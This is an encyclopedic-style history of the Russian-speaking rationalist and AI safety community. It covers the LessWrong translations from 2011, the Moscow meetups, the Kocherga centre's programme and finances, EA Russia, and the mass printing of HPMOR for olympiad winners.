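# The Russian-speaking rationalist and AI safety community

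## LessWrong in Russian: the translations and the first meetups

The Russian-speaking rationalist community is made up of readers of LessWrong, an English-language forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Since about 2011, they have translated its posts into Russian, and have debated them and held meetups in Russian. Some later worked on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The best documented group was in Moscow, but the community has also included Russian speakers from Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and elsewhere. Almost all records of the early years are participants' own forum posts and meetup notices, so most attendance figures are the organisers' counts.

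According to the EA Forum wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson launched the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and in March 2009 Yudkowsky used his essays from it to start LessWrong, a community site. The essays, which readers call the Sequences, cover cognitive biases, probability as a measure of belief, the philosophy of science, and the danger Yudkowsky saw in an AI that was far more capable than people and did not share their goals. Researchers now use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and treat it as one part of AI safety.

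Yudkowsky put many of the same ideas into a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), which he published online from 2010 to 2015. In it, Harry investigates magic the way a scientist would. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in California taught these ideas in short workshops, with exercises in planning and in catching one's own errors. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others the most, has always had many members in common with LessWrong. The essays and the novel reached Russian speakers first, and the workshops and EA eventually followed.

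### The Russian site and its translators

By the spring of 2012, a small group of volunteers was translating Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sequences into Russian on its own site, lesswrong.ru. A separate team translated HPMOR at hpmor.ru. The lesswrong.ru volunteers later translated work by Scott Alexander, an early LessWrong regular who started the blog Slate Star Codex around 2013 and followed it with Astral Codex Ten. The February 2023 version of LessWrong's wiki page *Translations Into Other Languages* lists whole sequences on the Russian site, as well as single posts from Yudkowsky's and Alexander's sites. Most other languages on the page have a few individual essays, though Hebrew also has a complete HPMOR.

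The Sequences are awkward to divide among volunteer translators. *Less Wrong and non-native English speakers* (kilobug, November 2011) suggested that members might polish the English of foreign contributors, and the replies soon turned to translation. The commenter falenas108 pointed out that Yudkowsky coins phrases such as "how an algorithm feels from the inside" and reuses them in dozens of essays without explaining them again. If each translator renders the phrase differently, readers lose track of the argument. Another commenter thought translators could gradually settle on shared wording if the site let people edit one another's work.

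Finding proofreaders for the Russian drafts seems to have been harder than finding translators. In *Native Russian speakers wanted for proofreading*, a post of 20 May on the English forum, a participant in the translation asked for native speakers who could spend about 40 minutes on one translated sequence. Volunteers had to write in before learning the text's title or seeing other people's opinions of it, so that neither would influence their own. Four days later there was one volunteer. The translator tried again with *Native Russian speakers wanted (for proofreading LW texts, again)*, this time asking for an hour or two.

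The year was almost certainly 2013 or 2014. The contact address belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded to work on AI risk, which adopted that name and the matching web address only in early 2013. The first name in the address is Nickolai, and Nickolai Leschov worked at MIRI between 2012 and 2014, by his own account, as executive assistant to Luke Muehlhauser, its director at the time. So at least one employee of the institute closest to the Sequences was helping with the Russian version, although the readers he needed were unpaid and scarce.

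The procedure was stricter in April 2014, after volunteers had translated *Smarter Than Us*, Stuart Armstrong's short book on the risks of machine intelligence. In a post titled *Russian native speakers wanted as editors (translating “Smarter Than Us”)*, the organiser asked only for people who had not worked on the translation. Each candidate had to translate the synopsis as a test before working on the full text.

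Four years later, Lesswrong.ru had a few hundred translated posts and 800 unique visitors a day. These figures come from *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, a retrospective from the summer of 2018 by a co-founder of Kocherga, the rationalist centre that opened in Moscow in 2015. It also lists a wiki of more than 100 articles and a page on the social network VK with 13,000 followers. A Slack chat had over 1,500 registered members, but only 150 of them were active in a given week and about 50 wrote anything. That last number is probably the best guide to the size of the community, in the ordinary sense of people who talk to each other, because the other figures measure an audience.

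The essays also circulated as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the 2015 collection of 333 essays from the Sequences. LiveLib, a Russian site for readers, has an entry for an amateur translation and recommends it as the place to start for anyone who wants to follow LessWrong's discussions. A reading club at Kocherga went through the Sequences volume by volume and kept shared notes in Russian on what members would now do differently, what they had not understood and where they disagreed.

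In January 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grant fund for work on AI safety and other long-term risks, paid $13,000 for six months of work on Russian translations of AI safety texts, such as those on LessWrong and its technical sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. The figure comes from Longterm Wiki, an online database that copies the fund's grant records and marks this entry as not yet checked. The grant was small even for the fund, which in the same month gave Robert Miles $82,000 for videos, podcasts and community-building on AI safety in English.

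In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put a large body of supplementary material online. A Russian-speaking LessWrong member began translating this material and complained that its sentences were too long. The translator had to split one, about natural selection and modern medicine, into three in Russian, and suspected that much English writing on AI safety has the same problem.

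### The argument over whether to translate

People on LessWrong have doubted the value of translation from the beginning. In the thread that kilobug started, ArisKatsaris questioned whether a significant number of people who could benefit from the Sequences had not made learning English a priority, arguing that English is so useful that anyone remotely rational would have done so. Vladimir_Nesov remarked that most active members from other countries seemed safely fluent. That is true but weak evidence, because people who aren't fluent in English are unlikely to be active on an English-language forum.

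Viliam_Bur replied that this reasoning leaves out people such as a 13-year-old with a bad teacher, an adult who had tried to learn English and failed, or someone who had sensibly learned another language first. Another commenter, prase, added that English good enough for most purposes may not be good enough for essays on philosophy. Viliam_Bur also proposed translating a few articles as a test and seeing how many people discussed them. If the same two or three people wrote all the comments, the translator should stop, but if there were ten or twenty, continuing might be worth the translator's time.

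A Slovak translator came close to running that test, with discouraging results. The translator spent more than a year on the Sequences, although friends advised against it because they thought anyone serious about rationality would read them in English anyway. Some people shared the translation on social networks, but nothing further happened. The translator estimated that about five people in Slovakia were interested in rationality, and those who came to a meetup had found the community online without the translation. The translator concluded that the friends had probably been right. Years later, when a Russian speaker asked on LessWrong how to write about AI safety for a Russian audience, the same translator warned that very few people, possibly none, can both debate AI safety meaningfully and have trouble reading English. A second commenter agreed from experience, saying that the most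 productive students at university already relied on English material.

The Russian translations had a different result. Fifty people writing in a chat every week comfortably passes Viliam_Bur's test, even if a translated essay didn't bring all of them there. Part of the difference comes from the number of speakers. Russian has something like 250 million and Slovak about five million, so if Slovaks had taken to the Sequences at the Russian rate, a Slovak site would have had around 16 visitors a day and one person in a chat. A commenter on the Slovak result similarly guessed that a translation needs some minimum number of potentially interested people before it shows any effect, and thought the Russian versions of the Sequences and HPMOR had reached that number. On this view, the Slovak result mostly shows how rare the interest is, and is little evidence of whether Slovaks (or Russians) can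 read English.

The organiser of the Moscow meetups wrote in March 2013 that only a few members spoke English well enough to attend a CFAR workshop. Many members may still have managed to read the Sequences in the original, since reading is easier than speaking English for several days. In *Moscow* (2017), the notice for a January meeting, the organisers linked to Russian pages and apologised for not translating them. They explained that most members came through channels other than lesswrong.com, but added that people who did arrive from the English site were very often a great fit for the group.

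The objection holds up reasonably well for AI safety research, because the field publishes in English and anyone who joins it will need the language sooner or later. But it doesn't account for timing. A teenager may meet these ideas in Russian at 14 and read papers in English at 19. One participant in the AI safety discussion said that even fluent adults may prefer their own language when they are not at work, which is perhaps when they are most open to a new subject. The few hundred essays on lesswrong.ru cannot show how often that happens, but the later printing of HPMOR for winners of school olympiads is a better test.

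Machine translation has weakened the case for translating by hand. Around 2022, a reader called EniScien commented on kilobug's old thread that, at the rate they were learning English, they would have needed another ten or fifteen years to join the forum, but an online translator let them read the site and even post on it. Machine translation still makes mistakes where wording matters. One LessWrong member recently criticised an AI developer's statement about a two-week pause in training after reading it in Russian, apparently in an unedited machine translation, which most naturally meant that the pause had just begun. In the English original, the two weeks were already over.

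### Meetups in Moscow, 2011 to 2014

Readers in Moscow were meeting before the site had much on it. On 2 July 2011, about 15 people gathered in a building of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology to discuss what rationality means and whether it is rational to choose immortality. A participant commented under the notice, *Meetup* (2011), that the main result was that people interested in rationality and "AI friendliness", as alignment was then called, had found each other. The first announcement already combined rationality with transhumanism, the hope of overcoming ageing and other human limits through technology.

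Alexey Turchin, who appears in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* under his forum name, turchin, was one of the organisers in 2011 and 2012. His subject was global risks, meaning catastrophes that affect all of humanity. He was still speaking on it after the group moved to Kocherga, where one programme listed him presenting a roadmap of the topic. Moscow rationalists were thus already discussing AI risk in 2011, although most of what the group did over the next three years was practice in thinking.

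The regular series began in May 2012 with another organiser, who posts as Yuu. Five people came to the first meeting, in a Subway restaurant, where they discussed the translation site and made plans. The gathering the previous summer had drawn three times as many, so the growth that followed was partly a recovery. In September Yuu put up an online form for newcomers and decided that the group should do exercises as well as talk. Eight to ten people came each time through the autumn. In January 2013 a new member who worked at Yandex, the Russian search company, offered a room in its office. Attendance averaged 13 in the first months of the year and had reached 17 when Yuu reported on the group in March.

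The exercises came partly from LessWrong's guide to running meetups, and CFAR staff helped adapt them. Calibration, the practice of matching one's confidence to how often one is right, took up the most space in Yuu's report. The organiser read out ten questions with numerical answers, such as the wingspan of a Boeing 737, and each person wrote down a range they were 90 percent sure contained the answer. If seven of a person's ten ranges contained the answer, their 90 percent ranges were really about 70 percent ranges. In a second round, people marked statements true or false and gave a probability for each answer. In Yuu's worked example, the average stated confidence is 73 percent and the score is 65 percent, which Yuu counted as good calibration. That may be right, but with ten questions luck alone moves the score by about 13 points either way. A commenter from another group, which used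 20 or 30 questions, objected that ten was too few.

To help people correct themselves, Yuu had them imagine choosing between two games with the same prize. They would win the first if the true number was inside their range, and the second, a lottery, nine times in ten. Someone who claims 90 percent confidence but prefers the lottery is not quite that confident and should widen the range. In other exercises, members restated a political text without its vaguest words, looked at a decision as if it were someone else's, or worked out how much a piece of information would be worth before looking for it. Afterwards they played Liar's dice, a bluffing game.

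From 2013 the meetings covered more subjects and drew more beginners. The first weekday session, *Moscow, Applied Rationality for beginners* (2013), was an evening of introduction and practice in April at a separate venue. In June, *[Moscow] How to use your brain* (2013) at Yandex covered awareness and one approach to rational choice, and ended with games. By the following February the members were mostly giving each other talks. *Moscow, Different Reports* (2014) covered genetics and epigenetics, a book on decision-making, the psychology of happiness and possibly cognitive behavioural therapy. Some members began filming the talks, and others invented Fallacymania, a game about logical fallacies that the group was still playing years later.

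The Moscow group also tried betting, which LessWrong's writers recommend as a way to find out what people really believe. It set up a prediction market several times, with everyone's bets on a shared whiteboard, but people lost interest quickly. The organisers then issued their own currency so that any two members could settle a disagreement between themselves. They called the coins yudcoins, after Yudkowsky, and at first made them from something new and cheap at every meeting, such as pasta tubes, buttons or rubber bands, which presumably kept people from bringing their own. Printed cards came later, at Kocherga. The co-founder who told the story in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* added that the group was "not a phyg", LessWrong's coded spelling of "cult".

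By the middle of 2014, a typical meeting drew between 30 and 40 people, and sometimes 50. St Petersburg also had a group, with its own mailing list. In October, Tara (2014) wrote to that list in *CFAR is coming to the UK*, inviting Russian members to workshops in England the next month. One member promised to pass the message on and mentioned a Russia-wide group on VK. Teaching the material in Russian was the obvious solution for the many people who could not follow a workshop in English or could not travel to one.

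The Moscow organisers made their first serious attempt at such a workshop at the end of 2014, but it failed when several key members left after what the co-founder calls "some drama". The co-founder does not say what caused it. Attendance at a single meeting never again reached 50, though by 2018 the co-founder believed the community as a whole had become significantly larger than in 2014. Two of the members who stayed had decided before the split that the group should have a permanent place of its own.

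## Kocherga, a rationalist centre in Moscow, 2015 to 2022

One of those two members was Vyacheslav (Slava) Matyukhin, who had brought the meetups to Yandex's office in 2013 and who wrote *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*. He and another member, who posts as Pion, had found a venue by August 2015 and opened it to the public in September. Matyukhin paid for the opening and most of the later losses with a stock bonus from Yandex, which he estimated at $50,000 to $100,000 in total.

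"Kocherga" is Russian for a fireplace poker. The name refers to an evening in Cambridge in 1946 when Ludwig Wittgenstein picked one up during an argument with Karl Popper about whether philosophy has any real problems. Witnesses never agreed on whether he threatened Popper with it. The centre had four rooms in the semi-basement of an apartment building. The largest held 20 people comfortably and 40 at most. Another had decorations about Gödel, Escher and Bach, after Douglas Hofstadter's book. A room that already had Chinese-style wallpaper became the Chinese Room, which is also the name of John Searle's thought experiment about whether a computer can understand language.

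### An anticafe with a narrow programme

Kocherga was an anticafe, a business that charges for time spent there and provides free drinks, snacks and games. Moscow already had a growing number of them before Kocherga opened, according to The Moscow Times' *Anti-Cafes Develop As Outlets for Youth* (2013). At Kocherga, a receptionist noted when each visitor came and left, and the visitor paid 2.5 rubles (about four US cents) a minute. Most events cost nothing extra, and regulars could buy a monthly pass for $40 to $80.

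The programme started small. According to a schedule in the collected forum comments *All of Slava Matyukhin's Comments + Replies*, about a year after the opening LessWrong meetups, lectures for beginners and EA meetings alternated on Sundays. There were also practice sessions on Fridays and a new reading group for the Sequences. By the summer of 2018 Kocherga held 40 to 50 events a month, with three to five people at the small ones and 20 to 30 at the large ones.

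In a typical week that year, there was a practice session on planning and a mathematics seminar on combinatorics on Monday. Tuesday was for "street epistemology", which involves questioning people about why they believe something and how confident they are. It drew about 20 people every week, more than any other regular event. Matyukhin thought newcomers often found it more approachable than the Sequences, since it usually deals with religion and pseudoscience. On Wednesday a guest gave a talk, and afterwards people played games. Thursday was for nonviolent communication, a method of discussing feelings and needs without blame, and Friday was for the Sequences. On Saturday there was a talk on cognitive reappraisal, changing how one feels about an event by interpreting it differently. At the Sunday meetup, members discussed the Great Depression, theories of rational choice and a CFAR checklist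 of good habits.

Members had invented some of the games themselves. *Games in Kocherga club* describes three, Fallacymania, Tower of Chaos and Scientific Discovery. In Tower of Chaos, players worked out the hidden rules for where people could stand on a Twister mat. Scientific Discovery was a version of Zendo, a game in which players build examples to work out a secret rule. In the Kocherga version, everyone took their turn at once.

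Other anticafes in Moscow filled their schedules with board games, film clubs and poetry nights. Kocherga refused art classes, poetry evenings and yoga from outside organisers, though it might make an exception for a known member. Matyukhin called this a Schelling fence, LessWrong's term for a boundary people fix in advance because each small step past it would make the next one easier. Kocherga relaxed its limits a little over time, and by 2018 it had two video game consoles, which it had long avoided.

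### The two-day workshop

Matyukhin originally wanted Kocherga to run workshops like CFAR's, which the Moscow group had failed to do in 2014. By August 2018 the team had held its two-day workshop 15 times, for more than 150 people in all, and had sometimes spread the same material over three weeks. Groups had between 6 and 15 participants.

The first day opened with Goal Factoring, in which people list everything they hope to get from an activity and look for a better way to get each item. Someone who goes to the gym for exercise and company might get more of both by playing football. In Inner Simulator, participants pictured an outcome in detail and noticed whether it would surprise them, because a gut expectation may contain information that a stated plan leaves out. They used the same skill in premortems, where they imagined that a plan had already failed, asked what had most likely gone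 wrong, and changed the plan to prevent it.

The day's last main class was on expected utility, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The class covered the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which proves that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising such a sum. It also covered prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. For example, many people turn down an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, although it is worth $25 on average, because losses matter more to them than gains. A bonus class covered Resolve Cycles, in which people set a timer for a few minutes and try to solve a problem before it rings.

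On the second day, participants wrote trigger-action plans, such as "when I sit down at my desk, I will close my email", and learned about deliberate practice. In Aversion Factoring, which applies the approach of Goal Factoring to reluctance, they separated the reasons a task felt unpleasant to deal with each one. In Internal Double Crux, they argued both sides of an inner conflict in turn and looked for the belief that the conflict depended on. The bonus classes covered Getting Things Done, David Allen's system for managing tasks, and using the techniques to get better at the techniques themselves.

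The class on probabilities combined reference groups with Bayes' theorem, a rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that one in ten of a person's past projects finished on time. Those past projects are the reference group, and they give a new project odds of 1 to 9 of finishing on time. If the new project reaches its first milestone early, which is three times as common in projects that finish on time as in late ones, the odds rise to 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance, so the project will probably still be late.

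Matyukhin had never attended a CFAR workshop. The team built the course mostly from posts about CFAR's techniques and from the research behind them. He didn't get CFAR's handbook until the winter before his 2018 report, when a former participant gave him a copy. He found that the two courses covered the same topics and did not contradict each other. Kocherga's was shorter, but it taught Bayes' theorem, which he had heard CFAR left out, and he believed it covered expected utility and prospect theory in more depth.

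The match with the handbook is good evidence that the team had reconstructed CFAR's course accurately, but it doesn't show whether the course improved anyone's decisions. In 2018 Matyukhin was still hoping to work out how to study that. There was at least demand for the course, since he doubled the price that year from $160 to $320 and noticed no significant drop in sales.

### Why the centre lost money

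Matyukhin published Kocherga's monthly budget in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* along with an appeal for donations. Visitors paid 2.5 rubles a minute, or about $2.40 an hour. The last column shows how many hours of visits at that rate would cover each cost.

| Monthly cost, 2018 | US dollars | Visitor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 3,500 | 1,458 |
| Salaries of receptionists and one manager | 1,700 | 708 |
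| Matyukhin's living expenses | 1,000 | 417 |
| Taxes | 900 | 375 |
| Tea, coffee, cookies and other supplies | 800 | 333 |
| Repairs and new equipment | 500 | 208 |
| Cleaning | 300 | 125 |
| Total | 8,700 | 3,625 |

So covering the rent alone took about 1,460 visitor-hours a month. Kocherga had around 1,000 visits a month, so the average visit would have had to last more than three and a half hours to cover all the costs. Time charges brought in $5,000 to $5,500 a month, equivalent to a little over two hours a visit, which paid for rent and salaries but not much else.

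Workshops and other courses brought in another $1,500 to $3,500. They were a far better business than selling time, since ten people paying $320 each brought in as much as 1,300 hours of visits. Total revenue was still only $6,000 to $9,000, and Matyukhin put the usual loss at $1,000 to $3,000 a month. He had enough cash for two or three months at most.

He thought anticafes in general were bound to earn little. An ordinary cafe takes roughly $10 an hour per customer, while an anticafe takes $2 to $2.50. Both compete for the same premises, so rents settle at a level that only the more profitable businesses can comfortably pay. An anticafe has to fit in four or five times as many people to take as much money from the same room. He said some managed this by cutting prices and filling their rooms with school students who came for the video games.

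Friends had told him dozens of times that Kocherga should add art, history, public speaking and music because its interests were too obscure to support it. He replied that popular topics would turn it into an ordinary anticafe, and that the people he most wanted to attract could tell from an unusual programme that the place was for them. He was willing to lose some visitors and income to keep the programme unusual.

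This is a reasonable case for keeping the programme narrow, but it explains only part of the loss. Kocherga was not yet overcrowded, and Matyukhin admitted that the team could have built the community faster and that Moscow had plenty of suitable people they had not reached. He also thought bad air conditioning was driving some visitors away, but he did not have the $5,000 for an upgrade. He believed Kocherga could break even within a few months. But he had been overconfident about this in each of the two previous years, and he told readers that he distrusted his own predictions.

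### The 2019 grant and the 2021 review

A crowdfunding campaign in 2017 had raised $7,000, and the 2018 appeal brought in some monthly pledges. Matyukhin then turned to EA funders. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) rejected his application in the winter of 2018 and asked him to reapply. The EA Meta Fund also turned him down and told him to apply for CEA's grants. He decided against it, partly because the next round had a limit of $150,000 and Kocherga might have had to compete with another Russian group. He explained this in the comments on *Kocherga's leaflet*, a February 2019 post about a flyer for people who came to Kocherga to collect their printed copies of HPMOR. A member of the Long-Term Future Fund's committee had seen the post and suggested applying to that fund, which had not occurred to him.

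The Long-Term Future Fund gave Kocherga $50,000, and fund manager Oliver Habryka explained why in its *April 2019* (2019) grant report. Kocherga had argued in its application that few EA groups grow from a monthly meetup into a large and productive community, and that it could become a model for doing so. The team wanted to hire two more people, improve the workshops and build a website where members could arrange private meetups. It also needed help covering its existing costs until it became profitable.

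Habryka was impressed by the size of the Russian community and thought its translations and the printing of HPMOR suggested competent organisers. He also liked Kocherga's emphasis on careful thinking. He expected most progress in the work he could judge to happen in the English-speaking world, so he cared most about whether talented people and ideas could move there from Russia. He worried most that closer ties to EA would weaken the emphasis on thinking, as he believed they had in some other groups. He knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the Russian community, though he suspected the language barrier was hiding them. He wanted to learn more about the community before making more grants like this one.

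Habryka's one clear mistake was to call Kocherga "financially self-sustaining". The budget Matyukhin had published eight months earlier showed a loss nearly every month, and his savings had been covering most of the losses. At the 2018 rate, the $50,000 grant would cover less than six months of Kocherga's full costs, or about two years of losses at $2,000 a month. It could keep Kocherga open or help it grow, but probably could not do much of both.

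Two years later, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* assessed the outcomes of 23 of the fund's grants. It rated Kocherga's "as successful as expected", the second-best of four grades. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, hoping to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time. Kocherga's website was in Russian and he found the centre hard to judge, so he wrote to Matyukhin and relied largely on the reply. Matyukhin said that the grant had kept Kocherga running until 2020, and that the centre had then become financially independent and moved to Zoom, where it held 8 to 12 events a week with 100 to 120 registrations.

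The verdict, then, was based mostly on Kocherga's survival. Eight to 12 events a week is about as many as Kocherga held in 2018, but registrations overstate attendance because people often sign up for online events and don't come. Sempere thought the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as three years before. His published notes do not cover whether the team hired the two people, whether workshop graduates made better decisions, or whether anyone had moved into the work Habryka cared about.

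The financial independence probably came from no longer having a venue. In the 2018 budget, rent, cleaning, supplies and repairs came to $5,100 of the $8,700, and most of the receptionists' pay was also a venue cost. Without the venue, workshop income alone could have covered most or all of the remaining expenses.

### Effective altruism groups before 2022

The other Russian group Matyukhin had not wanted to compete with was EA Russia, which developed after he had tried and failed to start an EA group himself. In a conversation that another EA Forum member wrote up, probably in 2016, Matyukhin said that five to ten people attended Kocherga's EA meetings. He and others had also run three "giving games", in which people choose which charity will receive a small sum from the organisers. In the first, 68 people gave away 100 rubles each, about $100 in all. The other two, at popular-science festivals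 in Moscow and St Petersburg, together reached more than 800 people. Only a few people went on to take part regularly.

At that time the Moscow organisers emphasised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Most Russian incomes were too low for this to work well. A software engineer at a large Russian company might take home $20,000 a year, and a tenth of that, the share many EA members pledge, is less than one month of Kocherga's rent. Poker players were an exception, because their incomes are similar everywhere, and at least one Russian player had donated substantially to MIRI. Matyukhin and his interviewer also guessed that Russians preferred to help relatives first, and other Russians told the interviewer that many people associated charities with fraud. When a commenter pointed out that EA's careers advisers recommended earning to give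 for only a small proportion of people, Matyukhin agreed that he had overemphasised it.

In 2016 five or six people formed a core EA team in Moscow and began translating the movement's handbook. Matyukhin later recalled that they were unsure what else to do. Those who thought AI safety was the only cause that mattered mostly wanted to study mathematics and computer science and eventually move abroad to work for MIRI or somewhere similar. Others thought people could do useful work without being hardcore rationalists, and that the group should perhaps support causes in Russia. These plans had little in common, and the team had too few volunteers for both. It faded for lack of time, organisational capacity and a shared vision. By 2018 several attempts to restart it had failed, and Matyukhin thought that one person with managerial skills and ten hours a week could make a large difference.

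By then the main promoter of EA in Russia was Alexey Ivanov in St Petersburg, who maintained the online resources and organised introductory talks and AI safety meetups. EA Russia, whose co-founders include Sasha Berezhnoi, had between five and seven committed organisers in the two cities in October 2018, according to EA Russia's *Plans and Goals*. They had translated the career guide of 80,000 Hours, EA's careers organisation, and had the email addresses of 2,000 people who had downloaded it. They held weekly discussions in St Petersburg. Because Russian law made it difficult to operate as a non-profit, they chose to operate as a business, which meant paying a 13 percent tax on grants.

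EA Russia responded to the dispute of 2016 by deciding to do both things but rank them. AI safety outreach was a high priority, and the organisers planned to keep it partly separate from EA so that it would not define the whole movement in Moscow. They would present it to mathematicians and computer scientists as a technical problem and leave human extinction for later, private conversations. Members in St Petersburg were meanwhile working with a Russian foundation to evaluate local charities, which was listed as low priority. Earning to give was not a priority, although the organisers were considering a fundraising drive among poker players and thought they could secure at least $250,000 to match donations. These plans gave people who disagreed about causes separate things to do, but the document gives no results for most of them.

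### Closure

Kocherga closed its rooms during the COVID pandemic and continued online for about two years. Kocherga's *Эссе с LessWrong* (2020) ("Essays from LessWrong"), the reading club's notes on individual essays, records some of that activity. In August 2020 members discussed Scott Alexander's argument for staying civil towards political opponents, and in December 2021 they read Nate Soares on guilt and on caring about strangers. The last entry, for a lecture on *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, ends with a warning that it is naive to expect an AI to arrive and put everything in order. It is dated 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

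Matyukhin left Russia after the invasion, and the project was "mostly dead since then", he told a LessWrong reader who asked whether Kocherga was still active. His reply is undated, but the reader mentioned that the previous comment was six years old, so it must date from 2024 or 2025. A few months earlier, the team had shut down its last remaining chats and archived the website. Matyukhin sometimes thought of writing a post-mortem but wasn't sure he ever would.

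## A rationalist novel for olympiad winners, and the way into safety research, 2018 to 2026

The copies of HPMOR that people collected at Kocherga in early 2019 came from a crowdfunding campaign that Mikhail Samin had launched in the summer of 2018. Samin had already published *The Gospel of the Flying Spaghetti Monster* in Russian and had led the Russian Pastafarian Church, part of a parody religion, for a year. With about 200 helpers, he planned to print 1,000 copies of the Russian translation of HPMOR.

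The campaign opened on 17 July 2018 on the crowdfunding site Planeta.ru and passed its target of 1.086 million roubles, about $17,000, within 30 hours. When it ended on 30 September, 7,278 people had paid 11.4 million roubles, about $175,000. This was a record for Russian crowdfunding, but a campaign for the Russian edition of the board game Gloomhaven broke it a day later. Samin's LessWrong profile still lists the novel's campaign as the most funded in Russian history.

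Samin used the money to print 21,000 copies, each a set of three hardback volumes of about 630 pages. Donations came to a little over $8 per set, which had to cover printing and postage. He could not sell the books because J. K. Rowling and her agents had refused to let the Russian publisher Eksmo publish HPMOR commercially. Samin promised to spend at least as much on books and shipping as the campaign raised, and Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation helped audit the campaign and confirm that it was non-commercial.

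### Where the 21,000 sets went

Samin usually uses "copies" to mean complete three-volume sets, but he sometimes counts single volumes, so his figures can look three times too large. The 21,000 sets make 63,000 volumes, so the 61,000 he once wrote must be a slip. The table lists his later counts in order.

| Date | Sets sent to olympiad winners | Sets sent to libraries | Sets left | Volumes left |
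|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 400 | not given | 8,000–9,000 | 24,000–27,000 |
| August 2024 | 1,400 | over 1,000 | over 7,000 | over 21,000 |
| Early 2025 | 1,500 | 2,126 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| May 2026 | not given | not given | 5,500 | about 16,500 |

About 11,000 sets went to the campaign's backers, roughly three sets for every two people. Sets for olympiad winners and libraries brought the total to 14,600, and several hundred more went to students of computer science and machine learning. Altogether, this is close to the 15,000 that Samin said he had distributed by early 2025, and leaves the 6,000 he said he still had.

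Distribution has since slowed a lot. About 500 sets went out between early 2025 and May 2026, and at that rate the rest would last about 14 years. Both counts are rounded, so the actual time could be quite different, but Samin has far more books than people to give them to. He had been asking the EA Forum for ideas since the winter of 2022–23. Readers suggested Harry Potter conventions, Ukrainian refugee organisations and Russian student societies abroad, though posting a set outside Russia cost $40 to $100.

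### Why olympiad winners

During the campaign, Samin had promised to give sets to winners of olympiads, the national and international competitions for school students. He began mailing them in large numbers in December 2022. Winners in mathematics, computing, physics, chemistry and biology could fill in a form and have the books delivered free.

prog.world's *We give the book “Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking”*, a machine translation of the project's announcement, includes the organisers' explanation of their choice. They believed HPMOR popularises critical thinking and effective altruism, and that talented people who read it would do more good in the world. They also collected recommendations from people this audience might trust, including a coach of Moscow's school mathematics team, the machine learning researcher Dmitry Vetrov and the literary critic Galina Yuzefovich.

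Winners in mathematics and computing could also ask for *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that AI systems should be uncertain about what people want and defer to them. About 250 of the first 400 recipients did. Samin later also offered *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the risks of human extinction and permanent collapse.

On the EA Forum, Samin wrote that he hoped readers would pick up some of the novel's values and pass the novel on to their friends. They would then get emails about 80,000 Hours and particular causes, and some would join the EA community and go further into the causes that interested them. He expected to have material in Russian for only one cause, AI alignment. He preferred to send books directly to students instead of leaving them in school libraries, because a student who fills in a form also provides an email address.

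He also saw a use for readers who never joined. He hoped that the Yandex School of Data Analysis, a leading place to study machine learning in Russia, would give hundreds of sets to its students. Some of them might one day be able to help prevent Russia from starting an AI arms race, and they would at least already know about the alignment problem. He also thought that future researchers who had read HPMOR would be easier to persuade not to build something dangerous.

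The plan depends heavily on the emails. The novel can make saving the world seem like a reasonable ambition, but it does not explain how to find a job in AI safety or what the work is like.

### The law on LGBT content

Samin originally planned to print the 80,000 Hours career guide in Russian and send it out with HPMOR, so that olympiad winners would know what to do after reading the novel. He changed this plan because of Russia's ban on what it calls propaganda of "non-traditional sexual relations." The ban had applied to propaganda among minors since 2013, and in December 2022 Russia extended it to material for readers of any age, including books. Samin understood the new law to cover all sorts of mentions of LGBT people. He was not sure whether HPMOR was at risk, but decided it was safer to give away a lot of books quickly. The winners received the novel without the guide, which came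 out only electronically.

The pressure on publishers has since grown. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Books are at the heart of everything* (2026) traces a wave of censorship to *Pioneer Summer*, a young-adult novel about a romance between two young men at a Soviet summer camp. The novel sold more than 200,000 copies in its first six months. Popcorn Books, a young-adult fiction publisher that had repeatedly been in trouble with the authorities, closed in January 2026, as the same outlet reported in *Russian publishing house that pioneered LGBT literature announces closure* (2026).

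*Pioneer Summer* is a poor guide to what would happen to HPMOR, because the romance is its whole subject, whereas Samin was worried about mentions in HPMOR. HPMOR seems to have stayed respectable for some time after the law changed. Samin wrote in early 2025 that Russia's largest broker had celebrated the New Year by advertising the novel and quoting Yudkowsky, and in May 2026 he was still giving sets away. But he was wary of some specialised schools, whose government-appointed heads might object if they read it. The sets in public libraries are probably at greater risk than those in people's homes, because officials can order a library to remove a book.

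### 1,500 addresses and one email

In January 2025 Samin posted *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* on LessWrong and the EA Forum. He wrote that he had contact details for 1,500 students and former students who had received the books, including more than 60 medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). He said that nobody was following up with them. He had no time to do it, and others in the Russian-speaking EA community were busy.

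The only thing that had happened was an email to some of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and a couple of them became fellows. Samin thought that most Russian-speaking researchers who understood the risks from AI could do more good by going through the list of medallists, writing to the promising ones and offering them a call than by continuing their own alignment research. He asked for someone to take this on. In May 2026 he was still asking for ideas about what to do with these readers.

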